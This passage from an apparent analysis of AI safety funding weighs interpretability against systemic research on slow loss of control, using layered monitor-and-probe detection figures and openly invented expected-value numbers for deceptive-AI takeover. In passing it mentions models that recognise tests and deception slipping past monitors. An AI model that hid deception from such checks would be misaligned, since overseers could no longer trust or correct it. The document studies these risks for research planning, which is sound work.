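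Nanda once thought interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. Current tools miss things, and failing to find deception in a model doesn't prove there is none. He now sees interpretability as one layer among several. A probe that uses little compute can check everything, and a test that uses more can then examine whatever the probe flags. A second layer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a text monitor misses 20% of harmful answers and a probe misses 50%, together they miss 10% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if the probe catches only answers the monitor also catches.

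People made most of these arguments with deception in mind, and some don't carry over to slow failures.

| Argument | For deception | For slow failures |
|---|---|---|
| Other methods work better (Charbel-Raphaël) | Weaker when models recognise tests | Strong where surveys or audits can measure the harm |
| Understanding a danger doesn't remove it (Charbel-Raphaël) | Applies | Applies even more, since companies may know and not act |
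| New knowledge has unforeseen uses (Ngo) | Applies | Applies, but nobody can say how much |
| It can explain alarming incidents (Shah) | Applies | Applies only if there is an incident |
| Checking each word for deception may be cheap (Vaintrob) | Applies | Doesn't help if every model is honest |
| It adds a cheap layer of defence (Nanda) | Applies | Applies once somebody has defined the harm |

### What one more unit of research is worth

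Even if interpretability has ten times as many researchers, that could be the right number. A funder needs to know what the next unit of research would add, say the next $10 million. One way to estimate it is

value = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × share of that risk the research removes)

Suppose a sudden takeover by deceptive AI has a 6% chance and a slow loss of control has a 12% chance. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

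| Next unit of research | Share of sudden risk removed | Share of slow risk removed | Total risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic research | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.006 + 0.060 = 0.066 |
| Interpretability, if it doesn't help with slow failures | 0.6% | 0% | 0.036 + 0 = 0.036 |
| Interpretability, if it helps somewhat | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.036 + 0.036 = 0.072 |

Systemic research is nearly twice as valuable as interpretability if interpretability does nothing about slow failures, but interpretability is more valuable if it removes more than 0.25% of the slow risk, half as much as systemic research does. The ranking also depends on how likely each scenario is. If each had a 9% chance, the two kinds of research would tie at 0.054 points even if interpretability didn't help in the slow scenario, and any help there would make it the more valuable of the two. Two funders who agree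 about everything in the table except how likely a slow failure is could therefore sensibly fund different research.

The size of each field matters because the easiest discoveries usually come first. If every doubling of a field's staff brings the same benefit, the next person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already there. With 600 people in interpretability and 50 in systemic research, the next person would add 12 times as much in the smaller field, if the two fields were otherwise equally useful. This is the best argument that the present split is a mistake, but it assumes that a field of 50 can train and supervise newcomers as well as a field of 600.

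Adding up the rows also leaves out how systemic research could make interpretability more valuable. The earlier calculation for a company suggested that interpretability does much more to get a problem corrected when a law has dealt with the cost of acting. Systemic research could lead to such a law, so a funder might do best by supporting both.

### Would moving resources help?

Much of the money for interpretability can't be redirected, because Goodfire's investors expect a profit and companies pay interpretability teams partly to understand their own products. Cancelling every interpretability grant in *A genealogy of AI safety* would free $1.04 million, enough to employ five people for a year at about $200,000 each. Donors have much more influence over where new money goes, especially if their giving triples in 2026, as forecast in the funder bulletin.

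People at the start of their careers are also easier to redirect than established researchers. Charbel-Raphaël moved from interpretability to helping found the French Center for AI Safety. He quotes Ngo's advice that a newcomer could plausibly, within six months, write something that advances AI governance. Someone who trains probes could apply much the same skills to groups of agents. They would be less useful for working out whether a ministry could still do its job without its AI systems, and a funder would do better to hire people who study public administration for that work.

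Multi-agent researchers certainly have work to do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) proposes tests for groups of agents, new infrastructure and documentation for them, and rules on who is liable when they cause harm. Arb lists 62 recent outputs for its multi-agent headings and 202 for interpretability, counting some more than once. That is roughly 1 to 1.5 outputs per person in multi-agent research and 0.2 to 0.5 in interpretability. But the number of papers is a proxy that researchers can easily raise, and several of the 62 are essays. The studies of petrol prices, hiring models and social media feeds are better evidence that researchers can measure harm at the level of a market or an institution.

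Such studies also need access to data, which funding alone can't secure. The petrol study relied on a German law and the hiring study on a cooperative company. X kept public data from researchers even though European law required access. A larger grant wouldn't have solved that problem, but a regulator with the power to demand the data might have. Funders can pay lawyers and policy specialists to argue for such powers, but a legislature has to grant them.

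Rejected proposals already give funders some evidence of whether they neglect gradual risks. To gather more, they could offer equal sums for interpretability and systemic research on slow failures, and have one panel score all the proposals for how much they would reduce that risk. If the best rejected systemic project scored 8 out of 10 and the weakest funded interpretability project scored 6, it would make sense to move money to systemic research. If the panel ran out of good systemic proposals before spending the money, the field would need trained people or access to data more than larger grants. Because the panel's scores are only a proxy for reduced risk, funders should check three years later whether any company, court or regulator has acted differently because of the research.

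Evidence could also justify a shift towards interpretability. Researchers could run the experiment proposed earlier, using a probe on the activations of a bank's models to look for unwanted accounts. If the probe found many that a simple classifier and direct questions to the models had missed, and the bank then stopped opening such accounts, even a funder who cared only about slow failures would have a good reason to pay for more probes.
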